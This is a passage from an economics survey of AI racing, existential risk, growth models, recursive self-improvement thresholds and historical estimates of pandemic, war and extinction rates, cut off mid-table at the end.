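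Suppose a firm's profits grow by 8 percent a year while it advances and shrink by 6 percent a year while its rival advances. The table shows the approximate percentage change in a firm's expected profits over a year.

| | 5% hazard, rival races | 5% hazard, rival stops | 10% hazard, rival races | 10% hazard, rival stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm races | −3 | +3 | −8 | −2 |
| Firm stops | −11 | 0 | −16 | 0 |

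At a 5 percent hazard, each firm does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both stopped. At 10 percent, each firm wants to stop only if the other does too.

Now suppose the hazard rises gradually from zero. The firms would jointly do best to stop when it reaches 2 percent, the rate at which profits grow when both advance. Fudenberg and Koh's results imply that they continue until it reaches 8 percent, even if each sees immediately when the other stops. At that point a firm can safely stop, because it knows its rival will notice and prefer to stop too. If firms learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, racing forever can become self-sustaining, which makes disaster certain.

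The firms in this race care only about profits, so they stop later than a society that counted the deaths would. Rising wealth makes a planner more careful, but it doesn't have that effect on these firms, because doubling all profits changes nothing in the table.

Firms have more room for restraint if they can pause and start again. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model this case, assuming that safety research advances at a steady rate and that danger arises only when the leading firm gets ahead of it. When the hazard is low, racing is the only outcome among strategies that depend on the current state of the race. At intermediate levels, either racing or restraint can last, and at high levels only restraint does. Faster safety progress favours restraint, but restraint is harder when firms can hide their latest models, because a firm can then build a larger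 lead before its rival responds.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models how the number of competing firms affects risk. Firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms put a larger share into speed, which raises the risk. With enough firms, all of them race even though each would expect to lose from developing the technology.

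Firms may take great risks even when a disaster would hurt only the firm that caused it. In the game used in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two companies that always play safe earn 59 points each. A company that always takes risks while its rival always plays safe earns 121.6 points if it avoids disaster. If the companies can choose only between these two strategies, mutual safety is stable only if the chance of disaster is at least 51.5 percent.

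### The case against growth

Since the Club of Rome published *The Limits to Growth* in 1972, critics of economic growth have argued that rich societies should stop pursuing it. Existential risk seems to strengthen their case, because growth has brought nuclear weapons and the tools to engineer pathogens, while further consumption adds little to the welfare of people who are already rich.

Aschenbrenner argues in *The Risks of Stagnation* that "it is stagnation that is risky and it is growth that leads to safety". A country that stops growing still has its nuclear weapons, and it never becomes rich enough to want much more protection from them. In the 2024 model, technological growth can slow without ruling out survival, but it must not stop. With the simulation's values, survival remains possible if technology grows in proportion to t^6, which means growth of 0.6 percent a year after 1,000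 years and 0.06 percent after 10,000.

Critics of growth could accept much of this. The planner in that simulation eventually gives up more than half of the growth in consumption for more safety. The model's "technology" includes vaccines and better disease detection, which a country could improve without growing its whole economy. Leigh likewise thinks that framing the question as growth versus regulation is too crude, and that the mix of innovations matters more.

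The weakest part of the pro-growth argument is the assumption that richer societies will buy the safety they can afford. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that poor policy could reduce or reverse the benefits of faster growth, and they do not oppose regulating dangerous technologies. In their model, strict regulation is one of the main ways growth makes the world safe.

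## Models of AI, research and economic growth

The models in the previous section take the speed of technological progress as given or let a planner choose it. Economists use other growth models to study how much AI would change that speed. These models describe an economy as a set of tasks and treat research as another set that machines might take over.

### Tasks, workers and machines

*Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses a task model like that of Korinek and colleagues. In the model, firms give each task, such as painting a car, to workers or machines, whichever is cheaper.

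In this model, automation raises growth mainly by moving tasks from people to machines, which improve faster. Suppose a machine's cost has just fallen to match a worker's, at $3 per unit of work. Switching to the machine saves nothing at first. But if the machine's productivity grows by 5 percent a year and the worker's by 0.5 percent, ten years later the machine costs $1.84 per unit and the worker would cost $2.85.

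How much this adds to total output depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks. With two groups of tasks and σ at 0.5, total output *Y* is given by

1/Y = a/Y₁ + b/Y₂,

where *Y₁* and *Y₂* are the amounts of each group's work. In a competitive market, the first group's share of all costs is s = aY/Y₁, and the second group's share is 1 − s = bY/Y₂. If machines start to do the first group's work for nothing and in unlimited amounts, a/Y₁ falls to zero. Then 1/Y is just b/Y₂, which equals (1 − s) divided by the old level of output. Output has therefore risen by a factor of 1/(1 − s).

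If the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is 1/2, free and unlimited software would raise American GDP by about 2 percent, because software accounts for about 2 percent of GDP. If the free tasks made up 90 percent of costs, output would rise tenfold. For other values of σ below 1, output would rise by a factor of (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ)), where s is the free tasks' share of costs.

| Share of costs that becomes free and unlimited | Output if σ = 0.3 | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 0.75 |
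|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| 33% | 1.2 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| 90% | 2.7 times | 10 times | 1,000 times |
| 99% | 7.2 times | 100 times | 1 million times |

The second row is roughly Jones and Tonetti's example of AI doing all the work that people could do remotely at a computer. They use σ = 0.3 in their main calculations.

These figures hold the labour and capital in the other tasks fixed, as if people whose work AI took over then stopped working. If those people and the machines they used could do the remaining work equally well, output would rise by a further factor of 1/(1 − s). With σ at 0.5, free software would then add about 4 percent to output, and automating 90 percent of costs would raise it a hundredfold. The true effect is probably somewhere between the two sets of figures, since a programmer would need time to retrain as an electrician.

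### Bottlenecks

When σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is below 1, a task's share of spending shrinks as the task gets cheaper. If AI does ten times as much of a task that used to take half of all spending, and σ is 0.5, that share falls to 9 percent. Further progress on the task then adds little to output, because most spending now goes on tasks that have not improved. Economists call these unimproved tasks weak links or bottlenecks.

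*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026) uses computers to illustrate how weak links limit productivity. People today have about 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as people in the 1970s, but are nowhere near 100 million times as productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but somebody still has to decide which matrix to invert. Jones adds that weak links may delay AI's benefits but not its dangers, since a hacker can do great damage by breaking a single link.

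Long-run growth depends on whether machines can eventually do every task. If people must always do some of the work, even just 5 percent, growth eventually slows to the rate at which people get better at that work. If machines can do everything, labour no longer limits output, and the economy can grow as fast as machines can build more machines.

Suppose a fully automated economy produces 40 cents of output a year per dollar of capital, invests a fifth of its output and loses 5 percent of its capital to wear each year. Its capital then grows by 0.2 × 40 − 5 = 3 percent a year. If better technology doubles the output per dollar of capital, growth rises to 11 percent, and another doubling raises it to 27 percent. In today's economy, better technology raises the level of output but increases its growth rate only temporarily, because the number of workers does not rise with output.

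In a chapter of a 2019 book on the economics of AI, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones found that bottlenecks could hold growth back, but that growth could be explosive if AI automated all production and all research.

### Why ideas get harder to find

Most growth models since the 1990s contain an equation for research. A common form is

Ȧ = c · R^λ · A^φ,

where *A* is the level of technology, Ȧ is how much it advances each year, *R* is research effort and *c* is a constant. If λ is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the number of discoveries, for example because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent φ measures how past discoveries affect new ones. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate of technology:

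Ȧ/A = c · R^λ / A^(1−φ).

When φ is below 1, a fixed number of researchers produces slower and slower growth, because ideas get harder to find. Jones and Tonetti set λ at 1 and φ at −2, based on earlier estimates from American data. At those values, keeping growth at the same rate takes eight times as many researchers each time technology doubles.

Growth is constant only if research effort grows fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. Technology then grows λ/(1−φ) times as fast as research effort. This ratio is the return to research. With Jones and Tonetti's values it is one third, so if research effort grows by 3 percent a year, technology grows by 1 percent. Rich countries have grown steadily by employing ever more researchers, which they cannot do forever if their populations stop growing.

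### When growth speeds up without limit

AI could change this by letting better technology supply more research effort.

1. Suppose each 1 percent rise in technology raises research effort by *q* percent, so that R = A^q.
2. Putting this into the equation for research gives Ȧ/A = c · A^(λq + φ − 1).
3. If the exponent is negative, growth slows as technology advances. If it is zero, growth is constant. If it is positive, every advance makes the next one come faster.
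4. The exponent is positive when q × λ/(1−φ) is greater than 1.

The feedback from technology to research must therefore be strong enough to overcome the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Without automation, *q* is close to zero, so the feedback cannot be that strong.

AI software is the simplest case. If AI does all the research on AI software, the number of AI researchers depends on how many copies the available chips can run. Doubling the software's efficiency doubles that number, so *q* is 1. Progress then accelerates if the return to research is above 1, even without new chips.

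Progress is much faster above this threshold than below it. Suppose λ is 0.6 and efficiency takes a year to double for the first time. If φ is 0.6, the return to research is 1.5 and each doubling takes 13 percent less time than the one before. Ten doublings, a thousandfold gain, take 5.8 years, and efficiency becomes infinite in under eight. In practice, progress would speed up until it reached some limit that the equation leaves out. If φ is 0.2, the return is 0.75, each doubling takes 15 percent longer than the one before, and ten doublings take 20 years.

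A second feedback loop runs through the economy. Better technology raises output, and part of that output pays for more chips, laboratories and researchers. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines both loops in a model with several sectors, in which discoveries in one sector help research in others. Growth is explosive if the loops together are stronger than the diminishing returns to ideas. In a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI, fully automating software research and 5 percent of the research in other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years.

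Jones and Tonetti also include both loops, but get very different results. They run their model twice. In the first run, machines improve as they have across American business since 1950. In the second, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. They measure the feedback's combined strength on a scale where anything above 1 is explosive.

| | Machines improve as in all business | Machines improve as in the computer industry |
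|---|---|---|
| Strength of feedback | 0.95 | 2.06 |
| Growth at the start, in 2020 | 2% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% in 2075 | nearly 10% in 2040 |
| Long-run result | 19% a year | infinite income before 2060 |

In the business case, income per person in 2060 is only 13 percent higher than if growth had stayed constant. Even in the computer case, the explosion takes about 40 years because people remain essential to some tasks for most of that time. If people must always do a small share of the tasks, growth never explodes or reaches 19 percent, although in the business case this makes no noticeable difference for about 75 years.

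The long-run result in the business case is very sensitive to the strength of the feedback. If the population grows by 1 percent a year, feedback of 0.90 gives long-run growth of 9 percent, feedback of 0.95 gives 19 percent, and any value above 1 makes growth explosive. No historical data could provide such a precise estimate of the feedback. The slow start is more robust, but it assumes that AI will spread through the economy much as earlier machines did. The computer case is also flawed because it begins with growth at about twice its actual 2020 rate. Neither case uses any evidence about AI itself.

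### The case for explosive growth

People who expect explosive growth often argue from history. For most of the past, better technology fed more people, and more people had more ideas. That loop weakened when families in richer countries began to have fewer children. Tom Davidson argued in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy that AI could restore the loop, because better technology would lead to more AI systems, which would produce more ideas. *The Transformative Effects of AI on International Economics* (2023) reports that Davidson saw a more than 30 percent chance that human-level AI would arrive in time for growth to reach 30 percent a year by 2100.

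The argument for explosive growth does not need optimistic assumptions about research, because doubling the number of workers, machines and buildings should roughly double output even with no new ideas. An economy cannot currently buy twice as many workers, but it could buy twice as many AI systems and robots. If it reinvested its output in them, all its inputs would grow together, and any new ideas would raise output further. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed this argument and nine objections to it in 2023. They found explosive growth plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour, but thought high confidence was unwarranted.

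*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023, revised 2025 and 2026) compares many such models. One of its most robust results is that automating production, so that machines can make more machines, would change growth dramatically even if AI did no research.

Critics' first objection is bottlenecks. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes most of the disagreement between the two groups to their views on weak links. But Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't prevent an explosion if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) also forecasts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, mainly because it assumes earlier automation than Jones and Tonetti do. All of them could accept the formula for weak links, but they disagree about how soon machines will be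 able to do the last tenth of the work, which growth theory can't be used to predict.

Another objection is that ideas are getting harder to find, but this matters less if research effort can grow much faster than it has in the past. The world's stock of AI chips is growing about 3.3-fold a year. If AI did all research, research effort grew at that rate, and the return to research were only one third, technology would eventually advance by nearly 50 percent a year, even without explosive feedback. Spending on chips could not keep growing that fast for long, though, because it would soon exceed the size of the economy. Research effort could then grow only as fast as output and better chips allowed.

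It may also be impossible to use so many researchers at once. The equation for research assumes that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion, whether there are a thousand or a trillion. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* calls this implausible, because some steps have to wait for the results of others. If such steps make up a tenth of a project, even unlimited researchers can make it only ten times as fast. AI systems that think faster can shorten these steps too, unless they are physical experiments. The paper still concludes that automated research would probably produce a technological explosion.

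Sceptics can also point out that American growth has stayed near 2 percent a year for 150 years, through electrification and the spread of computers. This is good evidence that a technology can be very important without changing the growth rate. It is weaker evidence about machines that can do every task, because no earlier technology came close to doing so. In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth stays steady for a long period and then accelerates.

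Politics could slow AI-driven growth. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Countries competing with each other might put themselves at a disadvantage by holding back, but high growth needs factories, power stations and mines as well as software, and opponents can delay those too.

### AI that improves AI

AI research is an obvious place for the feedback to begin, because the companies that build AI systems can use them immediately. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes a loop in which better AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, which then builds still better systems.

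In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether AI progress has become self-sustaining, meaning that it would keep accelerating even if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stopped growing. Fully automating research would not guarantee this, because ideas might get harder to find faster than AI improved. Full automation would also be unnecessary if AI made human researchers productive enough.

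Their condition multiplies three numbers, and progress is self-sustaining if the product is greater than 1:

(return to research) × (gain in research effort per unit of AI capability) × (gain in capability from better algorithms).

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks into one scale. They set the return to research at 1 because the efficiency of AI algorithms and the resources spent on improving them have both roughly tripled each year. They estimate the third number at 6.5 from the relationship between computing power and index scores. The remaining number must therefore be at least 1/6.5, or about 15 percent more research effort for each extra point on the index.

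Nobody has measured that number directly, so Cunningham and colleagues estimate it from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported being four times as productive with the company's AI as without it. They assume that AI gave the engineers no benefit in early 2025, when the index was 16 points lower, which implies a gain of 9 percent per point. Because this is below 15 percent, they conclude that progress was not self-sustaining over that period.

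Their conclusion is reasonable but less secure than it looks. One newer estimate is that algorithms become ten times as efficient each year rather than three times, which would lower the threshold to about 7.5 percent, below the measured 9. The 9 percent figure is also an average over 16 points, so it hides any recent change. If productivity had doubled over the last four points alone, the recent gain would be 19 percent per point. On the other hand, the fourfold figure is probably an overestimate, and it covers only the part of research that people do. If that part is about a third of the total, which is one estimate of researchers' share of the cost of training a model, the gain falls to about 3 percent per point. The available data are not enough to tell whether the threshold is close.

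Other evidence suggests that AI's contribution is growing. In a comparison of research decisions, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for the company's 2025 models. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI grew 100-fold in six months.

Rapid early progress from using AI to improve algorithms might not last. Suppose an AI system relies on two algorithms that each use half of its computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even perfecting that algorithm would only double the system's overall efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. This is the weak-link problem within a single program. They also warn that AI might become very good at improving algorithms without becoming much better at most other work. Software and mathematics,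 where answers are easy to check, would then advance rapidly while the wider economy changed slowly.

Shortages of computing power for experiments could slow research too. An AI system that produces many good ideas still has to test them. Experiments used about 90 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024. Researchers have tried to estimate how easily extra thinking can replace extra experiments, but their results are inconclusive.

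Several models treat a large number of weak researchers as a substitute for a brilliant one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects that this implies enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT model. The paper therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, how much work AI does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power.

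Benjamin Jones (2025) makes a similar distinction for research in any field, from cancer treatment to software design. The effect of AI depends on the share of tasks it does, how productive it is at them and how strong the bottlenecks are. If σ is 0.5, AI that is infinitely productive at half of all research tasks doubles research output. AI that is ten times as productive as people at 90 percent of tasks raises it more than fivefold. Extending AI to new tasks can therefore matter more than making it more productive at those it already does.

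### Turning computing power into dates

None of these conditions gives a date. For that, a model needs some link between money, computing power and what AI can do. Tom Davidson published an influential model of this kind in 2023, and the research organisation Epoch AI released another, called GATE, in 2025. Both work in roughly the same way:

1. Investment buys computing power and pays for research on chips and algorithms.
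2. Multiplying computing power by the efficiency of algorithms gives effective compute. A system trained with algorithms that are three times as efficient counts as having used three times the computing power.
3. An assumed schedule gives the share of tasks that AI can do at each level of effective compute.
4. AI that does more tasks raises output and speeds up research, which leads back to the first step.

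In GATE, a planner chooses how much to invest by weighing consumption today against the later benefits of automation. In Davidson's model, investment follows assumed growth rates, which rise once people see how valuable AI has become.

The third step largely determines the date. Davidson's central assumption was that training AI to do all cognitive work would take about 10^36 operations with the algorithms of the early 2020s. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train. Cunningham and colleagues cite growth of four to five times a year in the computing power used for training. The table shows how many years after 2023 effective compute would reach a given level, assuming that AI has no effect on research.

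| Operations required | Computing power grows 4.5-fold a year, algorithms 3-fold | Computing power 4.5-fold, algorithms 10-fold | Computing power 2-fold, algorithms 3-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^33 | 7 | 5 | 10 |
| 10^36 | 9 | 6 | 14 |
| 10^39 | 12 | 8 | 18 |

Because computing power grows exponentially, even a thousandfold error in the estimate of how much AI requires moves the forecast date by only two to four years. This makes the models more useful than their huge uncertainties suggest. But the estimate could be wrong by far more than that, and there might be no amount that suffices if AI needs data or methods that computing power cannot replace.

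Davidson's best-known estimate is that it would take about three years to go from AI that could do 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to AI that could do all of them. This is still hard to check, because economic statistics reflect what firms use AI for rather than what it could do.

The evidence supports the early part of the chain, from investment to capability, well. Computing power has kept growing quickly, and newer estimates of the rate of algorithmic progress are higher than the old ones. The link from capability to output looks much weaker so far. In a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

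GATE's mismatch with the data is more obvious. With its standard settings, optimal AI investment in 2025 was about $25 trillion, around a fifth of world output. Actual investment was closer to 1 percent of American GDP, or about $300 billion. GATE's planner knows automation is coming and counts all of its benefits, while real investors are unsure about the technology and expect to keep only part of the gains. Chip factories also cannot expand 80-fold in a year. The gap is therefore weak evidence against eventual automation but good evidence that GATE's timing is too fast when read as a forecast. Epoch AI presented the model as a way to explore scenarios.

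### Wages and labour's share

Fast growth does not necessarily raise wages. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) summarises work by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which wages rise, stagnate or collapse as AI advances towards being able to do everything people can.

Wages depend on the relative pace of automation and investment. Automation lowers wages by pushing workers into fewer and fewer tasks, while investment in machines raises them by making the remaining human tasks more valuable. Wages can rise forever if there are always enough tasks too complex for machines. If machines can eventually do every task, wages collapse, and they may start to fall before then if automation outpaces investment.

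In Pascual Restrepo's 2025 model of a world in which computers can do all valuable work, wages are limited by the cost of the computing power that could replace workers. If $5 of computing power can replace an hour of somebody's work, no employer will pay much more than $5 for that hour. People may keep some jobs that growth does not depend on, but labour's share of income falls towards zero. Wages need not fall for this to happen. If labour receives 60 percent of income today and output rises tenfold while total wages stay the same, labour's share drops to 6 percent.

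In Jones and Tonetti's model, if people must always do a few of the tasks, these weak links eventually become so scarce relative to everything else that workers receive nearly all income. If machines can do everything, capital receives it all. In the intermediate case, capital's share settles at about 36 percent, close to its recent level. Whether machines can do the last few tasks therefore determines both how fast the economy grows and who receives the income.

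*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) finds a similar pattern. While AI is only a tool, its share of income shrinks as it becomes abundant, and people keep the income from cognitive work. Once AI can do all essential tasks, computing hardware and robots become the scarce inputs, and their owners receive almost all income.

Ownership of capital then matters far more than it does today. Growiec and colleagues cite Gini coefficients of 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution and more than 0.9 for ownership of public shares, on a scale from 0 (perfect equality) to 1 (one person has everything). They argue that taxing capital or spreading its ownership would be the most reliable way to share the gains, because wage taxes would raise little once wages were a small part of the economy.

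## Estimates from historical data

The growth models in the previous section depend on numbers that cannot be derived from theory, such as how quickly ideas get harder to find, and calculations about catastrophe depend on how often disasters happen. Researchers have tried to estimate these numbers from records of epidemics and wars, reconstructions of the world economy since the Stone Age, and a decade of data on AI companies.

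### Pandemics

Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, gathered records of 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945. They measured an epidemic's intensity as the share of the world's population it killed per year. The influenza of 1918–1920 killed about 5.7 people per thousand per year, more than any other epidemic in the record. Death counts exist for only 182 of the epidemics. Another 108 killed fewer than 10,000 people each, and the remaining 105 have dates but no count.

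Among the more intense epidemics, the probability of exceeding an intensity *i* is roughly proportional to i^(−0.71). This is a very fat tail, since an epidemic ten times as intense is only about five times as rare. The tail kept the same shape over the centuries, but the number of epidemics per year varied ninefold, so Marani and colleagues held the shape fixed and let the frequency vary.

By this method, an epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza was a once-in-91-years event when it happened. At the frequency of epidemics in 2000–2019, the interval is 400 years, though it would fall to 127 years if new diseases emerged three times as often. An epidemic as intense as Covid-19 occurs about once every 59 years. Covid-19 might have killed up to eight times as many people without lockdowns and other precautions, and an epidemic of that greater intensity occurs about once every 209 years.

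The record stops at 1945 because vaccines and effective treatments ended many later epidemics. The tail therefore reflects diseases that people could do little to treat. Modern medicine should make it thinner, but air travel and laboratory accidents could make it fatter.

In a conference abstract, Marani and colleagues extended the curve much further and estimated that, if a vaccine takes a year, a pandemic that kills most of humanity should now occur at least once every 12,000 years on average. Killing half of humanity in a year would take an epidemic almost 90 times as intense as the 1918 influenza. On the published curve, six in ten epidemics at least that intense would kill fast enough to wipe out everyone within the year. No recorded epidemic comes close to that intensity, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the formula. The main text of the published article omits the estimate.

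### Wars

Deaths in war also seem to have a fat tail. González-Val (2014), in *War Size Distribution*, fitted a power law to two standard datasets of battle deaths and reported strong support for it. The exponent was always below 1, which means the largest wars dominate the average loss. In the version published two years later, González-Val found only moderate support and could not reject a log-normal distribution, whose tail eventually becomes thinner than a power law's.

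The choice between them matters little for ordinary wars and a lot for extinction. Suppose one war in 10 kills at least 100,000 people and one in 100 kills at least 10 million. Both distributions can match those two figures:

| Deaths | Share of wars, power law | Share of wars, log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 million | 1 in 32 | 1 in 28 |
| At least 1 billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,700 |
| 8 billion | 1 in 2,800 | 1 in 16,000 |

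It would take hundreds of large wars to tell 1 in 32 from 1 in 28, and history has not supplied them.

A plain power law also allows a war to kill more people than exist. To avoid this, Cirillo and Taleb's *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015) stretches the scale of deaths so that the world's population corresponds to infinity, estimates the tail on that scale, and converts the result back. The resulting average death toll per war is at least 1.5 times the average in the records, because the worst possible wars have not yet happened. This correction is sensible for the average, but it provides little information about a nuclear war, since nearly all the wars in the data involved other weapons.

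### The natural risk of extinction

The length of time that humans have survived is evidence about the natural risk of extinction. If the annual hazard rate δ is constant, the chance of surviving *T* years is below 10 percent when δ exceeds 2.3/*T*. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 200,000 years, so a natural hazard rate above 1 in 87,000 a year would have given us less than a 10 percent chance of surviving this long. Andrew Snyder-Beattie and co-authors used this reasoning in 2019 and lowered the bound to 1 in 870,000 a year, or roughly 1 in 8,700 per century, by counting the whole genus *Homo*, which is about 2 million years old.

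A problem with this argument is that no one can observe their own extinction. If a thousand inhabited planets had a very high hazard rate, almost all of them would lose their inhabitants, but anyone left to write a history would find that their species had always survived. We might therefore learn nothing about the risk from our own survival.

This objection weakens the bound less than it might seem to. If the hazard rate were 1 in 10,000 a year, the few surviving observers should mostly live early in their species' history, not 200,000 years into it, unless intelligent observers take that long to appear. Evidence from other mammal species also helps, because people could exist to study those species whether or not they survived. Snyder-Beattie and co-authors found their bound consistent with the rate at which mammal species have died out.

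The bound applies only to natural risks. Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years, and by the same 10 percent standard, that record rules out only hazard rates above 2.8 percent a year. The record for engineered pathogens and advanced AI is even shorter. The natural rate is perhaps the best-supported number in the study of extinction, but most of the risk that worries people is human-made.

### Growth over thousands of years

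World output has grown far faster in the last two centuries than in the ten thousand years before them. Some economists see this as one long acceleration that could resume. The simplest version makes the growth rate *g* rise with the level of output *Y*:

g = a · Y^B.

If *B* is above zero, output becomes infinite after 1/(B·g) years, where *g* is today's growth rate. At 3 percent growth, that is 33 years if *B* is 1, and 67 years if *B* is 0.5.

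In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), Michael Kremer tested whether larger populations grow faster. For most of history, better technology mainly fed more people, so population is a rough measure of technology. A larger population also has more inventors, so it should grow faster. Using population estimates going back to one million BC, Kremer found that the yearly growth rate, in percent, was about 0.52 times the population in billions. Starting from the 3 billion people alive in 1960, this relationship implies an infinite population in about 2023.

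The physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues published a similar curve in 1960, which reached infinity on 13 November 2026. On that date, the world had a little over 8 billion people and its population was growing by less than 1 percent a year. The growth rate had peaked in the 1960s and then fallen as families had fewer children. Kremer's theory allowed for fertility to fall at high incomes, but the fitted curve did not.

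Kremer also had evidence independent of the curve. Rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia and Tasmania from the Old World around 12,000 years ago. By 1500, the more land and people a region had, the more advanced its technology was, which is suggestive but based on a handful of cases.

Robin Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000) divides economic history into periods of exponential growth, each faster than the last. Output doubled about every 230,000 years in hunting economies, every 900 years in farming economies, and every 15 years in the industrial economy. The hunting and farming modes each lasted until output had grown by a factor of a few hundred, but this pattern is based on only two transitions. If the industrial mode lasted for eight doublings, a 256-fold increase, it would take 120 years, and counting from 1950, the next mode would begin around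 2070. Hanson suggested only that a new mode might appear within a century, and that output might then double in days or weeks.

David Roodman's 2020 model, written for Open Philanthropy, added chance to the smooth curve. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, describe the underlying equation, which with the symbols above is

dY/Y = a · Y^B · dt + s · Y^(B/2) · dW.

The first term is the accelerating trend. The second adds random shocks of average size *s*, and because a shock changes *Y*, it also changes later growth. Roodman fitted the model to world output since 10,000 BC, and its median date for infinite output was 2047. He did not take infinity literally, but he concluded that the economy's long history looks unstable and that another explosion would fit that history. Growth in recent decades has been slower than the model predicted.

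### Can anyone trust the ancient data?

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI and its risks, argued in 2020 that most of the ancient figures are little better than guesses. Estimates of the world's population in 10,000 BC run from about 1 million to 10 million. Historians often filled gaps by assuming smooth growth between the dates they had evidence for, so a smooth curve may partly reflect that assumption. Garfinkel preferred an explanation closer to Hanson's, in which the agricultural and industrial revolutions were separate events with their own causes.

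The data are still good enough to show that growth sped up enormously. If the population was about 200 million in the year 1, it had grown by an average of 0.03 to 0.05 percent a year since 10,000 BC, depending on the starting figure. Either rate is tiny by modern standards. But we can't tell from the data whether growth sped up steadily or in two jumps. Defenders of the smooth curve argue that random shocks would produce long plateaus and sudden jumps even if the underlying trend were smooth.

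That makes the disagreement very hard to settle with more curve-fitting. It also matters less than the dates suggest, because both views allow for faster growth and neither gives a reliable date. On the smooth view, acceleration stopped because extra output no longer produced extra people. AI could restart it, but the timing depends on whether AI can replace people in research. On the other view, AI would have to be a third revolution, and the two earlier ones are too few to reliably predict when another would come.

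### Nordhaus's tests

William Nordhaus took a more cautious approach in a 2021 paper that asked whether an economic singularity was near. By this he meant a point after which improvements in computing and AI make growth rise rapidly. He worked out what should happen in economic statistics on the way there, and proposed six tests:

- Capital can easily replace labour.
- Productivity growth is rising.
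- Capital receives a rising share of income.
- The amount of capital per unit of output is rising, perhaps ever faster.
- Computers, software and other information capital make up a rising share of all capital.
- More and more productivity growth escapes the official statistics.

Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. A commenter on the online forum post *Are we approaching the singularity* accepted some of his analysis as evidence against a singularity soon, but doubted parts of his model, such as its persistently slow growth of physical capital.

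Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* updates the exercise every month. It keeps three of the six tests: productivity growth, capital's share and information capital's share. It drops two others because good data are hard to get. It also drops capital per unit of output because the theory is ambiguous, since each unit of capital might produce more and more in an economy where machines build machines.

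The lab adds other series, for a total of 12 indicators. One of the more original ones measures the share of spending on electronics that pays for capital rather than labour, counted across the whole supply chain. If that share reached 100 percent, machines would be making machines without people.

For each indicator, the lab fits a trend and its usual fluctuations to data up to 2019, then simulates what would have happened if the trend had stopped in 2010. A current value above 95 percent of the simulations counts as strong evidence of transformation, and one between 80 and 95 percent as mild evidence. On 1 July 2026 the results were:

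| Evidence | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business capital |
| Mild | Real interest rates; computing equipment's share of equipment; software's share of software and research capital; electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth of output, of total factor productivity and of labour productivity; the two supply-chain measures of capital's share; energy use |

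The lab sees no decisive evidence of transformation. Even the two results rated strong are weaker than that rating suggests, because both series were already rising before modern AI. The simulations hold the trend flat after 2010, so a series that only continues its earlier trend can count as strong evidence.

The neutral results on productivity are also only weak evidence that no transformation is coming, because Nordhaus's tests can confirm one that has begun but give little warning beforehand. Investment has to come before the output it makes possible. Wachter and Wachter, in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, report that the five largest American technology firms invested $380 billion in 2025, and that forecasts for 2026 were about double. Spending on this scale should raise the share of information capital well before it raises productivity, if it raises productivity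 at all. The growth models in the previous section can also produce decades of ordinary growth before an explosion.

### How productive is research on AI software?

If AI does all the research on AI software, progress accelerates when the return to research is above 1. If efficiency and research effort both grow at steady rates, the return is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort.

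Cunningham and colleagues, who settled on a return of 1, list several other estimates of how fast algorithms improve. One finds that the computing power needed to train a model to a given standard falls 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest. Others put the yearly gain at 3-fold, 3.5-fold or 10-fold, with the last two covering more than the initial training. Research effort is uncertain too. The leading laboratories' staff grew two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips 3.3-fold. Here is the return that each combination implies:

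| Yearly gain in efficiency | Return if research effort triples each year | Return if research effort doubles each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.4 | 0.6 |
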